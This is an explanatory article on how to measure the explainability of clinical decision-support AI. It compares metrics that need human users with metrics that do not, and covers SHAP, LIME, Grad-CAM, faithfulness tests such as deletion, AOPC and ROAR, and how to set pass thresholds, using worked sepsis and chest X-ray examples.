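# Measuring explainability in healthcare AI, with and without a human in the loop

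## What clinical AI explains and the two ways of measuring it

A clinical decision support system is software that uses data about a patient to give a clinician information for a decision, such as a warning, a probability or a suggested diagnosis. Many of these systems now use a machine learning model, a mathematical function that developers train by adjusting its internal numbers to fit the records of past patients. A model can be accurate and still give a doctor no reasoning to check, because its internal numbers, often millions of them, don't correspond to steps in medical reasoning. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to provide an account of how the model reached each output.

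The quality of that account is a separate question from the model's accuracy, and researchers have proposed many ways to assess it. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a 2025 expert seminar at which one speaker, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications. Attempts to sort these properties often start by separating those a computer can calculate alone from those that need people.

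Take an invented case. A hospital runs a risk score for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and in which early treatment matters a lot. Every hour the software reads each patient's measurements and outputs a probability of sepsis. For a 70-year-old woman two days after bowel surgery it gives 32 percent, where the average patient gets 8 percent, and beside the score it lists the main factors:

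| Factor | Effect on the score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| High lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen) | +12 |
| Fast breathing | +8 |
| Low blood pressure | +5 |
| Age | +2 |
| Normal temperature | −3 |

That list is an explanation. So is a heatmap, the usual form for scans. If a model labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia, a coloured overlay marks the regions that contributed most. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) adds other forms from medical imaging, including similar example cases and counterfactuals. A counterfactual for the surgical patient might be "with a normal lactate, the score would be 17 percent". A system can also produce a written rationale of a few sentences.

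### Where an attribution comes from

The hospital's developers could get their list of factors in two ways. They could use a model simple enough to read directly, such as a table that adds fixed points to the score for high lactate and for fast breathing. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) calls this explainable modelling. The model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe it. Or the developers could train a complex model and then apply a separate "post-hoc" method to explain its outputs. Post-hoc explanations are approximations, so they can misdescribe how the model reached its output even when that output is correct for the patient.

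A built-in explanation is guaranteed to be faithful to the model, but it may still be hard to understand. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, pass on a warning that a readable model stops being readable once it is too large for a person to hold in mind. For example, a points table with 400 rows is faithful but not much help at a bedside.

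Three post-hoc methods are very common in clinical work. All three are attribution methods, which score how much each input feature or image region contributed to an output.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. It starts from the base value, the output the model would give on average with no information about this patient (8 percent here). It then reveals the measurements one at a time and records how far the output moves at each step. The trouble is that the order matters. Strip the sepsis score down to two inputs and suppose that lactate alone would raise it from 8 to 16, breathing rate alone from 8 to 12, and both together to 28. If lactate comes first, it earns 8 points and breathing earns 12. If breathing comes first, it earns 4 and lactate earns 16. SHAP averages over the orderings, so lactate gets 12 and breathing gets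 8, and the two add up to the full rise of 20. For *M* features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out feature *i*, and f(S) is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of splitting an output into additive contributions satisfies three conditions together: the contributions sum to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature matters more. The weakness is in f(S), because most models cannot run with inputs missing and the software has to estimate what the output would have been. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, but in sepsis low blood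 pressure and high lactate tend to occur together, so the shortcut can run the model on combinations that few living patients have.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, imitates the model's behaviour around a single patient. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a linear equation with only a few features to the results, and the equation's coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's medical example, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the patient, there may be no linear equation that describes it. The copies are also random, which makes the explanation less stable,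 as Di Martino and Delmastro (2022) point out in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) is a method for explaining how convolutional neural networks, which scan pictures for patterns, label images. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids, each recording where in the image a learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for one label, say pneumonia, would respond to a change in each grid (the gradient). It uses the average response as that grid's weight and adds the weighted grids together to make a map. It then discards the negative values, so the map shows only evidence for pneumonia and none against it. The map is also coarse, although stretching it over the picture makes its colours look smooth. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14, so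 each cell would be 2.5 centimetres wide on a chest film 35 centimetres wide.

All of these methods explain the score. A contribution of +12 for lactate does not mean that lactate is making the patient ill, or that lowering it would help her.

### Scores with and without people

A metric without users is a score that a computer calculates from the model, the data and the explanation, without anyone using the system during the evaluation. For the sepsis list, an evaluator could take 5,000 stored records, replace the top-listed factor in each with an average value, and measure how far the model's scores fall. A metric with users requires people to read, judge or act on the explanation during the evaluation. The evaluator might give 20 nurses the same records with and without the list and count how often they call a doctor for the right patients. "Human in the loop" here means evaluation with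 users. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a proposal for health and well-being, similarly separates machine-centred from human-centred measures and adds a category for social issues.

One practical reason to measure explanations without users is that small changes in settings can generate thousands of different explanations, and no clinician will read them all. Nauta and colleagues also report the argument that people tend to prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, so a user study can penalise the method that most accurately exposes a model's unusual behaviour. The counterargument is that a score computed without users is a proxy, so someone has to show that it tracks something a clinician needs.

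*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) presents an older, widely used scheme that sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

| Level | People and task | Sepsis example | Users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Intended users, real task or part of it | Nurses decide which patients need a doctor | Yes |
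| Human-grounded | Often laypeople, simplified task | Volunteers guess the score from the list of factors | Yes |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody, a formal proxy | Software counts the factors in the list | No |

The top two levels roughly correspond to human-in-the-loop evaluation, and Di Martino and Delmastro classify them that way. But "evaluated with users" can mean either a trial with intensive care doctors or an online quiz with paid volunteers, so anyone judging a product should ask which it was. Even an "application-grounded" evaluation can be less realistic than a buyer might assume. Doshi-Velez and Kim include experts doing a shortened version of the task, so doctors reading stored records in an office would qualify.

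Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the proxies used at the bottom level most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the type of model or measure in question. For example, the factors in a list can be counted without users, but whether the count is a sensible metric depends on earlier evidence from users, such as a study showing that nurses cope better with five factors than with fifteen.

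Metrics that rely on experts' recorded annotations are the borderline case. Suppose radiologists outline the pneumonia on 500 X-rays, and a year later a computer measures how well a model's heatmaps overlap the outlines. The score depends on human judgement, but nobody looks at a heatmap while the computer calculates it, so by the definition above it is a metric without users. Nauta and colleagues classify it the same way. The score does not establish whether the radiologists would have found the heatmaps convincing, or even looked at them. The boundary is also unclear in Stumpf and colleagues' classification. They label faithfulness a property of the model but add that testing it may require a reference that people have verified, and they list stability under both model and human because someone may have to decide which patients count as similar.

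Ribeiro and colleagues ran "simulated" user experiments to learn about users without involving any. Software simulated a person who distrusts certain features and checked whether the explanations revealed when a prediction depended on those features.

### Four qualities that come apart

Most of the 250 properties are variations on a handful of ideas, and four of them do most of the work in clinical evaluation. *Faithfulness* is how far an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. *Stability* is how little the explanation changes when a change in the input or the training run should not matter. *Plausibility* is how far the explanation agrees with what experts consider relevant, whether or not the model used it. *Usefulness* is whether the explanation helps its intended user do the clinical task better or faster. (Lago and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration,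 use nearly the same four under slightly different names.)

An explanation can have any of these properties and lack another. Suppose doctors order urgent blood tests at night only for patients who already worry them. A test at 3 a.m. then predicts sepsis fairly well, and the sepsis model has learned to use this shortcut. A list of the model's most important inputs with "time of blood test" at the top would be faithful, but any clinician would find it absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a similar case in real data, where the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. An implausible explanation can be very valuable if a developer sees it, because it can reveal that the model relies on a shortcut.

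Suppose the software prints "lactate, breathing rate, blood pressure" beside every high score, whatever the model did. Clinicians would find the list plausible, since those are textbook signs, and it would be completely stable, but it would have no connection to the model. Heatmaps have a documented version of this problem. Nauta and colleagues describe work by Adebayo and others in which some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using the label. On a chest X-ray, such a map would trace the ribs and the border of the heart, and it could look anatomical.

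Faithfulness and stability can also conflict. If the model switches to a different set of rules at 38.3 degrees, two nearly identical patients at 38.2 and 38.3 may get almost the same score for different reasons. A faithful list of those reasons has to differ between the two patients, and this instability comes from the model.

Usefulness is the least tied to the other three. The surgical patient's list may be faithful, stable and plausible and still change nothing, because her nurse saw the lactate result an hour ago and has already called the doctor. The fake list that never varies could help on a busy ward by reminding staff to check lactate, so a benefit to users doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

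Looking at explanations is not enough to judge a model or the method used to explain it. If an explanation looks wrong, either could be at fault, and inspection cannot show which. If it looks right, that may only mean that the model is accurate. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) similarly argue in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that an explanation can convince people while providing little evidence that the prediction is dependable.

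### What evaluators have measured in practice

For years, researchers often evaluated explanations only by looking at them. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 33 percent had only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. Some 58 percent included a quantitative evaluation, and 22 percent included a user study. Only 23 percent of the user studies, or about 16 of the 312 papers, involved experts in the relevant field. Purely anecdotal evaluation became less common over the period, but the share of papers with a user study stayed near one in five. Many of the papers that did include measurements covered only one property, often plausibility.

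That is no longer current, and it covers AI research in general. For medicine, *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) reviewed 62 studies published between 2018 and 2025.

| What the studies reported | Studies out of 62 | Users needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness ("fidelity") | 16 | No |
| Case studies that clinical experts assessed | 12 | Yes, though the result is a description |
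| Stability ("consistency") | 10 | No |
| Clinicians' ratings of trust or agreement | 9 | Yes |
| Overlap of heatmaps with annotated regions | 6 | No |

About three quarters of the studies put explanations into a clinical tool without reporting any test of whether those explanations reflected the model. Only 18 of the 62 reported what Abbas and colleagues call clinical validation, a broad term that covers physician feedback and usability testing as well as pilot deployment. Only eight gave confidence intervals for their explanation metrics. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 user studies, but these are a small part of the field's output.

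The counts from Abbas and colleagues need some care. They call their review a meta-analysis in the title, but they pooled no effect sizes because the studies differed too much. They also state in one place that 22.5 percent of studies scored trust formally, but their own list has nine such studies (14.5 percent). More importantly, their selection criteria favour better-evaluated work. They required some evaluation of interpretability, transparency, usability or trust, and they excluded any study that scored below five on a ten-point checklist, which gave one point each for testing faithfulness and involving clinicians. Practice across the whole literature is therefore probably worse than 16 in 62.

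The terms used for these measurements can also mislead. Nauta and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean only that the explanation, run as a small model of its own, gives the same outputs as the original, and they stress that this is not faithfulness. A simple decision tree could reproduce the sepsis score for nearly every patient while using blood pressure where the original used lactate. "Consistency" is even more ambiguous. Lago and colleagues use it to mean that slightly different inputs get similar explanations, Nauta and colleagues use it to mean that identical inputs get identical explanations, and Lundberg and Lee use it as the name of one of the three conditions behind SHAP. A report that a system "scored 0.9 for consistency" could therefore refer to quite different experiments, and the only way to tell which is to read what the evaluators changed and what they compared.

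## Choosing what to measure for a given clinical use

It is safer to start with the claim made for an explanation, and ask which metric would come out differently if the claim were false, than to start with a list of metrics. An evaluator who starts with a list can nearly always find a metric on which the explanation does well. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, also put the explanation's purpose first among the 14 items they want developers to report.

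### From a claim to a metric

Suppose a vendor says that its heatmap lets the radiologist catch the model's errors. The radiologist would have to notice that the heatmap highlights the wrong area, doubt the output and overrule it. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) relies on this mechanism, treating faithfulness as a prerequisite and the user's judgement of plausibility as the way to spot a wrong output.

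A test of whether heatmaps reveal a model's errors should measure whether they overlap less with the regions that radiologists outlined when the output is wrong than when it is right. Software can calculate this from stored scans. Average overlap is not enough, because heatmaps could score well on average and look just as convincing on the scans that the model gets wrong. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) examined this link and found that the maps did not identify errors. For the convolutional network, the relation between plausibility and correctness even reversed from one hospital to another.

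A vendor whose heatmaps fail this check has little reason to pay for a study with radiologists. Heatmaps that pass might help radiologists catch the model's errors, but only a study with radiologists can show whether they do. That study has to count both the correct and the incorrect outputs that radiologists overrule, because radiologists who rejected every output because of the heatmaps would catch every error.

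If an explanation is said to tell the patient what could change the result, the evaluator must first establish whether "the result" means the model's score or the patient's health. For example, a clinic's software might tell a man that his risk of diabetes would be 14 percent instead of 20 if he weighed eight kilos less. An evaluator can check whether the score would fall to 14 by changing the weight in his record and running the model again. But no metric of the explanation can show whether losing weight would change whether he gets diabetes, because the model learned which people get diabetes, not what happens when one of them loses weight. The suggestion must also be something a person can act on. Brankovic and colleagues give the example of length of stay, which predicts that a patient will get worse when it is long but doesn't show the clinician what to do.

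| Claim | User | Property | Metric | Users needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It shows what the model relied on" | Developer | Faithfulness | Fall in the score when software replaces the top-listed factor | No |
| "It reveals shortcuts" | Auditor | Faithfulness, over the whole dataset | Share of importance outside the relevant anatomy, then the change in output when the evaluator alters that region | No |
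| "It points to the disease" | Radiologist | Plausibility | Overlap with regions that experts outlined earlier | No |
| "It doesn't change without a reason" | Nurse | Stability | Share of patients whose top factor changes when their measurements and score barely do | No |
| "It lets the radiologist catch the model's errors" | Radiologist | Usefulness | Wrong outputs overruled and right outputs followed, with and without the explanation | Yes |
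| "It speeds up urgent decisions" | Emergency doctor | Usefulness | Time to a correct decision, with and without the explanation | Yes |
| "It tells the patient what could change the score" | Patient | Faithfulness and usefulness | Share of suggested changes that produce the promised score; share of patients who can say what they would have to change | No for the first, yes for the second |

### How the user and the time available change the choice

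Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 XAI experts to rate on a five-point scale how important each of 12 criteria is for several uses of an explanation. Some of the average ratings differ a lot between uses.

| Criterion | Improving a model | Supporting a decision | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
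| Stability | 4.27 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Completeness (covers everything the model used) | 3.67 | 3.11 | 4.37 |
| Conveys the model's uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Answers follow-up questions | 3.33 | 4.29 | 3.89 |
| Agrees with what the user already knows | 3.18 | 3.17 | 2.97 |

Developers looking for a fault need an exact explanation and can tolerate a complicated one. Auditors may be looking for a problem that nobody suspects, so an explanation that leaves out minor factors could hide it. For someone making a decision, completeness ranked last among the 12 criteria.

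These ratings are opinions about imagined tasks. Each expert considered one of five applications, so only about seven considered medical diagnosis. Liao and colleagues also surveyed 32 online workers, who gave a broadly similar ranking, but for an investment app. Clinicians may well disagree with the low rating for agreement with prior knowledge, which is close to plausibility. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a study by Bienefeld and others of 112 clinicians and developers, in which the clinicians stressed clinical plausibility and the developers stressed the model's interpretability. If developers alone choose the metrics, they may leave out the property clinicians care about most.

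An auditor can look for shortcut learning across a whole dataset without inspecting images one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides every image into regions and ranks the regions by their importance to the model across the dataset. It then compares this ranking with those from two other models, a balanced baseline and a model that predicts a sensitive attribute, such as the patient's sex. If the ranking resembles the attribute model's more than the baseline's, the audited model may be using that attribute as a shortcut.

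Few existing evaluations show how to test explanations with patients. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 user evaluations of clinical systems and found that they had targeted clinicians, not patients. A hospital that shows explanations to patients will probably have to design its own test, and clinicians' ratings can't replace it.

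The choice also depends on urgency. In intensive care, Brankovic and colleagues expect counterfactuals to be impractical because they add to the doctor's mental load, whereas a doctor can read a short list of factors or a heatmap quickly. They also warn that details about uncertainty can overload a clinician under time pressure, but Liao's experts rated uncertainty near the top for decisions. An evaluator can resolve this disagreement for a particular ward by timing staff with and without uncertainty shown on the screen.

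Some types of explanation can take much longer to read than others. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants took 140 percent longer on average when they saw a structured attention graph, a detailed diagram, while ordinary heatmaps added no time. The software's delay also matters, and *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of medical imaging, recommends comparing it with the time the clinician has. For a cancer meeting several days away, a few extra minutes hardly matter, so the evaluator can concentrate on completeness and on whether the what-if answers are realistic.

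### The FDA researchers' framework

Lago and colleagues offer a ready-made sequence for medical imaging, posted as a preprint in 2025 and published in a journal in January 2026. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but their research paper is not agency guidance, and the journal version includes a disclaimer that it does not represent the FDA's views or policy. Following the framework therefore does not in itself satisfy a regulator.

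| Step | Criterion | What the evaluator checks | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consistency (stability) | Whether the heatmap stays similar after noise, rotation or a change in radiation dose | Nobody can rely on erratic explanations |
| 2 | Plausibility | Whether it matches experts' labels | An explanation that fails may offer no meaningful insight, whatever its connection to the model |
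| 3 | Fidelity (faithfulness) | Whether it reflects the model's internal workings | A plausible explanation can still mislead people about how the model reached its output |
| 4 | Usefulness | Whether medical professionals do the task better or faster with it | Studies with experts are expensive, so weak explanations should not get that far |

The first three steps use data the developer already has, and Lago and colleagues try them on synthetic mammograms. The fourth requires medical professionals. It covers clinical relevance (whether the explanation addresses what matters for the task) and interpretability (whether a clinician who is not an AI expert can understand it). For a model that rates breast density, for example, a relevant heatmap would highlight the dense tissue.

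The framework also includes a scorecard to accompany the product, with a descriptive part and a part giving the results for the four criteria. For the sepsis list, the descriptive part would name SHAP and the software version, and identify the intended users as ward nurses deciding when to call a doctor. It would also describe known failures, such as misleading contributions when two measurements rise and fall together, and how the developers validated the list. The card should also explain what each criterion means and how much weight it carries, so that nobody reads a high consistency score as proof of accuracy.

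The framework does not set passing thresholds. Lago and colleagues say that evaluators must set and justify these for each application, and that consistency may matter most in some applications and fidelity in others.

### Should plausibility come before fidelity?

Step two of this order has a serious problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used the same approach as several published systems to train neural networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In one of their two datasets, the positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from a single American hospital. The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but their performance fell by half on images from elsewhere. Heatmaps often highlighted the laterality markers, which are small letters that show left or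 right on an X-ray. The style of these markers differed between the two sources.

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker of the style more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them. The effect was significantly larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The heatmaps had therefore correctly shown that the model relied on the markers, which are not signs of disease.

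A plausibility screen would have rejected those heatmaps, because radiologists don't diagnose COVID-19 from a letter in the corner of the image. The developer might then have tried other attribution methods until one highlighted only the lungs, and the hospital would have received the same flawed model with a more reassuring heatmap. This can happen because a plausibility metric compares the explanation with prior knowledge, which is independent of the model (*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, 2022).

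Lago and colleagues give an example of this possibility, a flawed classifier that uses patient information in the background of an image. They note that an explanation highlighting that information would have low plausibility and high fidelity, and conclude that evaluators should assess the two properties independently. That seems hard to reconcile with a sequence in which an explanation has to pass the plausibility test before anyone measures its fidelity.

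Their argument about resources is a good reason to assess usefulness last, but it doesn't support assessing plausibility second. Plausibility usually needs experts to outline or label the relevant regions, while most fidelity tests need only computing time. If the aim is to save experts' time, fidelity should come first.

Their other reason is that an explanation should fit the human perspective, and they say they designed the framework for clinicians, not developers. This is reasonable if the model is already known to be sound and the only remaining decision is what to show on the screen, because a heatmap that makes no clinical sense is little help to a radiologist in the middle of a shift. But it doesn't explain how anyone established that the model was sound. Accuracy at a second hospital is not enough to establish this because, as DeGrave and colleagues warn, some shortcuts, such as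 the patient's sex or position, can work there too.

A better rule is to measure both properties before rejecting anything.

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Go on to a study with users | Investigate the model |
| **Unfaithful** | Reject the explanation, which could mislead people | Reject the explanation |

Explanations that are convincing but unfaithful to the model (the bottom left cell) are the most dangerous for clinicians, because nothing on the screen would warn them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people, which can produce convincing reasons with no guarantee that the model used them.

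This rule depends on being able to measure faithfulness, which is its weak point. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* calls fidelity the most crucial of the measures that need no users, but leaves it out of its procedure because the available metrics have not been validated. The procedure instead measures robustness first and then users' trust. An evaluator who shares these doubts about the metrics can still change a suspicious feature and see whether the output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

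Faithfulness and stability can conflict, and putting consistency first carries a similar but smaller risk of favoring less faithful explanations. The evaluator can reduce this risk by testing consistency on scans where the model's output stayed the same.

### Setting pass marks in advance

An evaluator who sees the results before setting criteria can usually find a reason to accept a score such as 0.71. Gambetti and colleagues therefore ask the team to define checkpoints and measurable criteria beforehand.

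*Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* includes a worked example that measures the robustness of Grad-CAM heatmaps for a pneumonia model on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). It accepts results up to 0.1. The stated reason is that the underlying model may make even a perfect explanation method look slightly unstable. That explains why the limit is above zero, but not why it is 0.1 rather than 0.05 or 0.2. The system passed with an average of 0.082, but the standard deviation was 0.108, so some results must have been above 0.1. A pass mark should therefore say whether it applies to the average or to a share of the patients.

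The size of the limit should come from the harm that an error would do. Take the sepsis list again, with invented numbers, and call a list wrong if some other factor affects the score more than the one at the top. The hospital expects 2,000 alerts a year. Its clinicians estimate that a wrong list would send the nurse to the wrong check one time in ten, and that one in twenty of those detours would seriously delay treatment. Each wrong list then has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a serious delay. If the hospital will tolerate one such delay a year, the limit is

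maximum error rate = 1 ÷ (2,000 × 1/200) = 10 percent.

The error rate in a sample can be lower than the true rate by chance, so the pass mark has to be stricter than the limit. With 300 test records, the hospital could allow at most 21 wrong lists, or 7 percent. If the true error rate were 10 percent, 21 or fewer wrong lists would occur less than one time in twenty.

The clinicians' estimates are the weakest part of this calculation, but writing them down lets other people challenge them. If the chance of a serious delay were 1 in 50, the limit would fall to 2.5 percent. Urgency lowers the limit in the same way, because a nurse with no time to check the list is more likely to follow a wrong one.

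Some scores have no direct link to harm. For example, nobody can say what happens to patients when the similarity between two heatmaps drops from 0.8 to 0.7. The evaluator can instead choose a metric closer to the decision, such as the share of patients for whom the brightest region moves to the other lung. Each property also needs its own pass mark, because in a combined score, high plausibility could make up for low faithfulness. Brankovic and colleagues similarly advise against adding up their ratings of relevance, coherence and actionability, and say that the threshold for each depends on the intended use.

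The pass mark for usefulness has to reflect how bad one kind of mistake is compared with another. Suppose a heatmap helps radiologists catch cancers that the model missed, but also leads them to recall some healthy women for further tests. If the hospital decides beforehand that one missed cancer is as bad as 20 needless recalls, the heatmap passes only if it causes fewer than 20 extra needless recalls for each extra cancer found.

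## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

Nobody knows a complex model's true reasons, so an explanation can't be checked against them directly. Most faithfulness tests instead change the patient's record and measure how much the model's output changes. Other tests damage the model to see whether the explanation changes too, or use a model simple enough for people to read. In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's output for patient x, and φᵢ is the importance that the explanation gives to feature i.

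### Deletion, insertion and AOPC

A deletion test removes features one at a time, from the highest ranked by the explanation to the lowest, and runs the model again after each removal. The outputs form a deletion curve. If the explanation is faithful, the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, because only features that the model hardly used are left. If the curve stays high and collapses near the end, the explanation ranked the most important features last. An insertion test starts from an empty record or a blurred image and restores the features in the same order, so a good curve rises early. Evaluators usually report the area under the curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

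Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned the deletion curve into a single number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ], summed from k = 0 to L

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original input, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k deletions, and L is the total number of deletions. The evaluator averages the result over all patients, and higher values are better. If AOPC and the deletion curve use the same deletion steps, AOPC equals the original output minus the average height of the curve, so the two scores measure the same thing.

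"Deleting" part of an image means overwriting its pixels. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels in each photograph with random values, covering 15.7 percent of the picture. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results to reduce the effect of chance.

For an explanation that only names a few factors, there are two simpler scores:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the named features)

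sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the named features)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model's score falls sharply without the features it names, and low sufficiency, meaning those features alone are enough to keep the score up. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They can also disagree about a single explanation. Suppose a model outputs 0.90 if either lactate is high or blood pressure is low, and 0.10 otherwise, and a patient has both. The explanation "high lactate" gets a perfect sufficiency of 0, because lactate alone keeps the score at 0.90. It also gets a very poor comprehensiveness of 0, because low blood pressure keeps the score at 0.90 when lactate is removed.

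### How the replacement value can reverse a ranking

A hypothetical sepsis model takes four inputs and outputs 0.90 for one patient. Explanation A ranks the inputs in the order lactate, blood pressure, breathing rate, heart rate. Explanation B ranks them in the order breathing rate, heart rate, blood pressure, lactate. The evaluator runs the deletion test twice, first leaving deleted fields blank and then replacing each deleted value with the median of the hospital's patients.

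| Features deleted | A, blank | B, blank | A, median | B, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **AOPC** | **0.43** | **0.29** | **0.30** | **0.35** |

For explanation A with blanks, the drops are 0, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.80, so the average drop is 2.15 ÷ 5 = 0.43. A does much better than the other explanation with blanks but worse with medians, although the model, the patient and both explanations are unchanged.

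One cause is that a missing laboratory test carries information. As with the blood tests at night, staff order lactate mostly for patients who worry them, so a model can learn that a blank means nobody was worried. Leaving lactate blank therefore counts as evidence against sepsis and lowers the score by 0.30. Filling it with the median lowers the score by only 0.10, because the median comes only from patients who had the test and so is a bit high. The reverse happens with breathing rate, because nurses record it for everyone. A blank means very little, so the score stays at 0.85, while the median is a normal rate, which counts against sepsis and lowers the score to 0.70.

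Both methods also create patients unlike any real one, as SHAP does when it treats features as independent. The model never trained on such records, so its output for them may reflect how it extrapolates more than what it uses in practice. This probably affects some models more than others. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found that explanations based on unrealistic combinations described decision-tree models fairly well but neural networks badly when the inputs were strongly correlated. They suggest, without having tested it, that this is because tree models can only return values they learned in training, whereas a neural network's output can be far from those values.

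Correlated features can make a deletion test misleading even when the altered records look realistic. If lactate and blood pressure both reflect the same failing circulation, deleting lactate first may barely change the model's output because blood pressure is still there. The output changes much more once blood pressure is also deleted, so a feature the model relies on can look unimportant because it was deleted first.

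The two fillers suit different tests. Medians are better for testing the nurse's list, because "High lactate, +12 points" compares a high value with an ordinary one. An auditor who suspects that the model exploits doctors' decisions to order tests should use blanks, because medians hide the effect of those decisions.

### Better replacements and retraining

Replacement values are more realistic when they come from similar patients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes marginal filling, which takes the missing values from patients in general, from conditional filling, which takes them only from patients who match this one on the remaining features. The two give the same results only if the features are independent. Conditional filling avoids impossible patients, but it requires a second model and plenty of data to estimate which values go with every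 combination of the others. It can also hide the model's dependence on a feature. If a patient's lactate is high and blood pressure predicts lactate well, the software will replace it with another high value, and the score will barely move even if the model depends heavily on lactate.

Deleting correlated features together takes less work. Shanklin and colleagues describe a procedure from the bank Wells Fargo that merges related measures of credit history into one factor before explaining a refused loan. A hospital could do the same with lactate, bicarbonate and blood acidity. The evaluator then can't tell which of the three the model used, and a clinician has to choose the groups. For missing tests, if the model has a separate input that records whether a test was ordered, the evaluator can delete only the result.

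The most expensive remedy is remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The evaluator deletes the top-ranked features from every record in the dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy:

ROAR drop at t = accuracy of the original model − accuracy of a model trained without the top t percent

Because the new model was trained on records with gaps, its accuracy won't drop just because gaps are unfamiliar. With a good explanation, accuracy drops sharply at a small t, and drops more than when features are deleted at random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a bad result for three attribution methods, which caused no drop until 70 percent of the pixels were removed.

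The 2018 procedure repeats the training five times for each method and each level of deletion, so testing three methods at five levels requires 75 trained models. A hospital that bought its model usually can't run this test because it lacks the training data. A flat accuracy curve is also ambiguous, since accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the information has been deleted.

*GANMEX* (2020) raises a deeper objection. ROAR measures a series of new models, so it mostly shows which features matter in the dataset. Suppose the sepsis model relies on lactate. A model retrained without lactate might learn to use blood pressure and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give a poor score to an explanation that ranked lactate first, even though that explanation was right about the model in use. This seems close to disqualifying for judging a particular clinical product, although ROAR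 can still help a researcher who wants to know which features in a dataset carry useful information.

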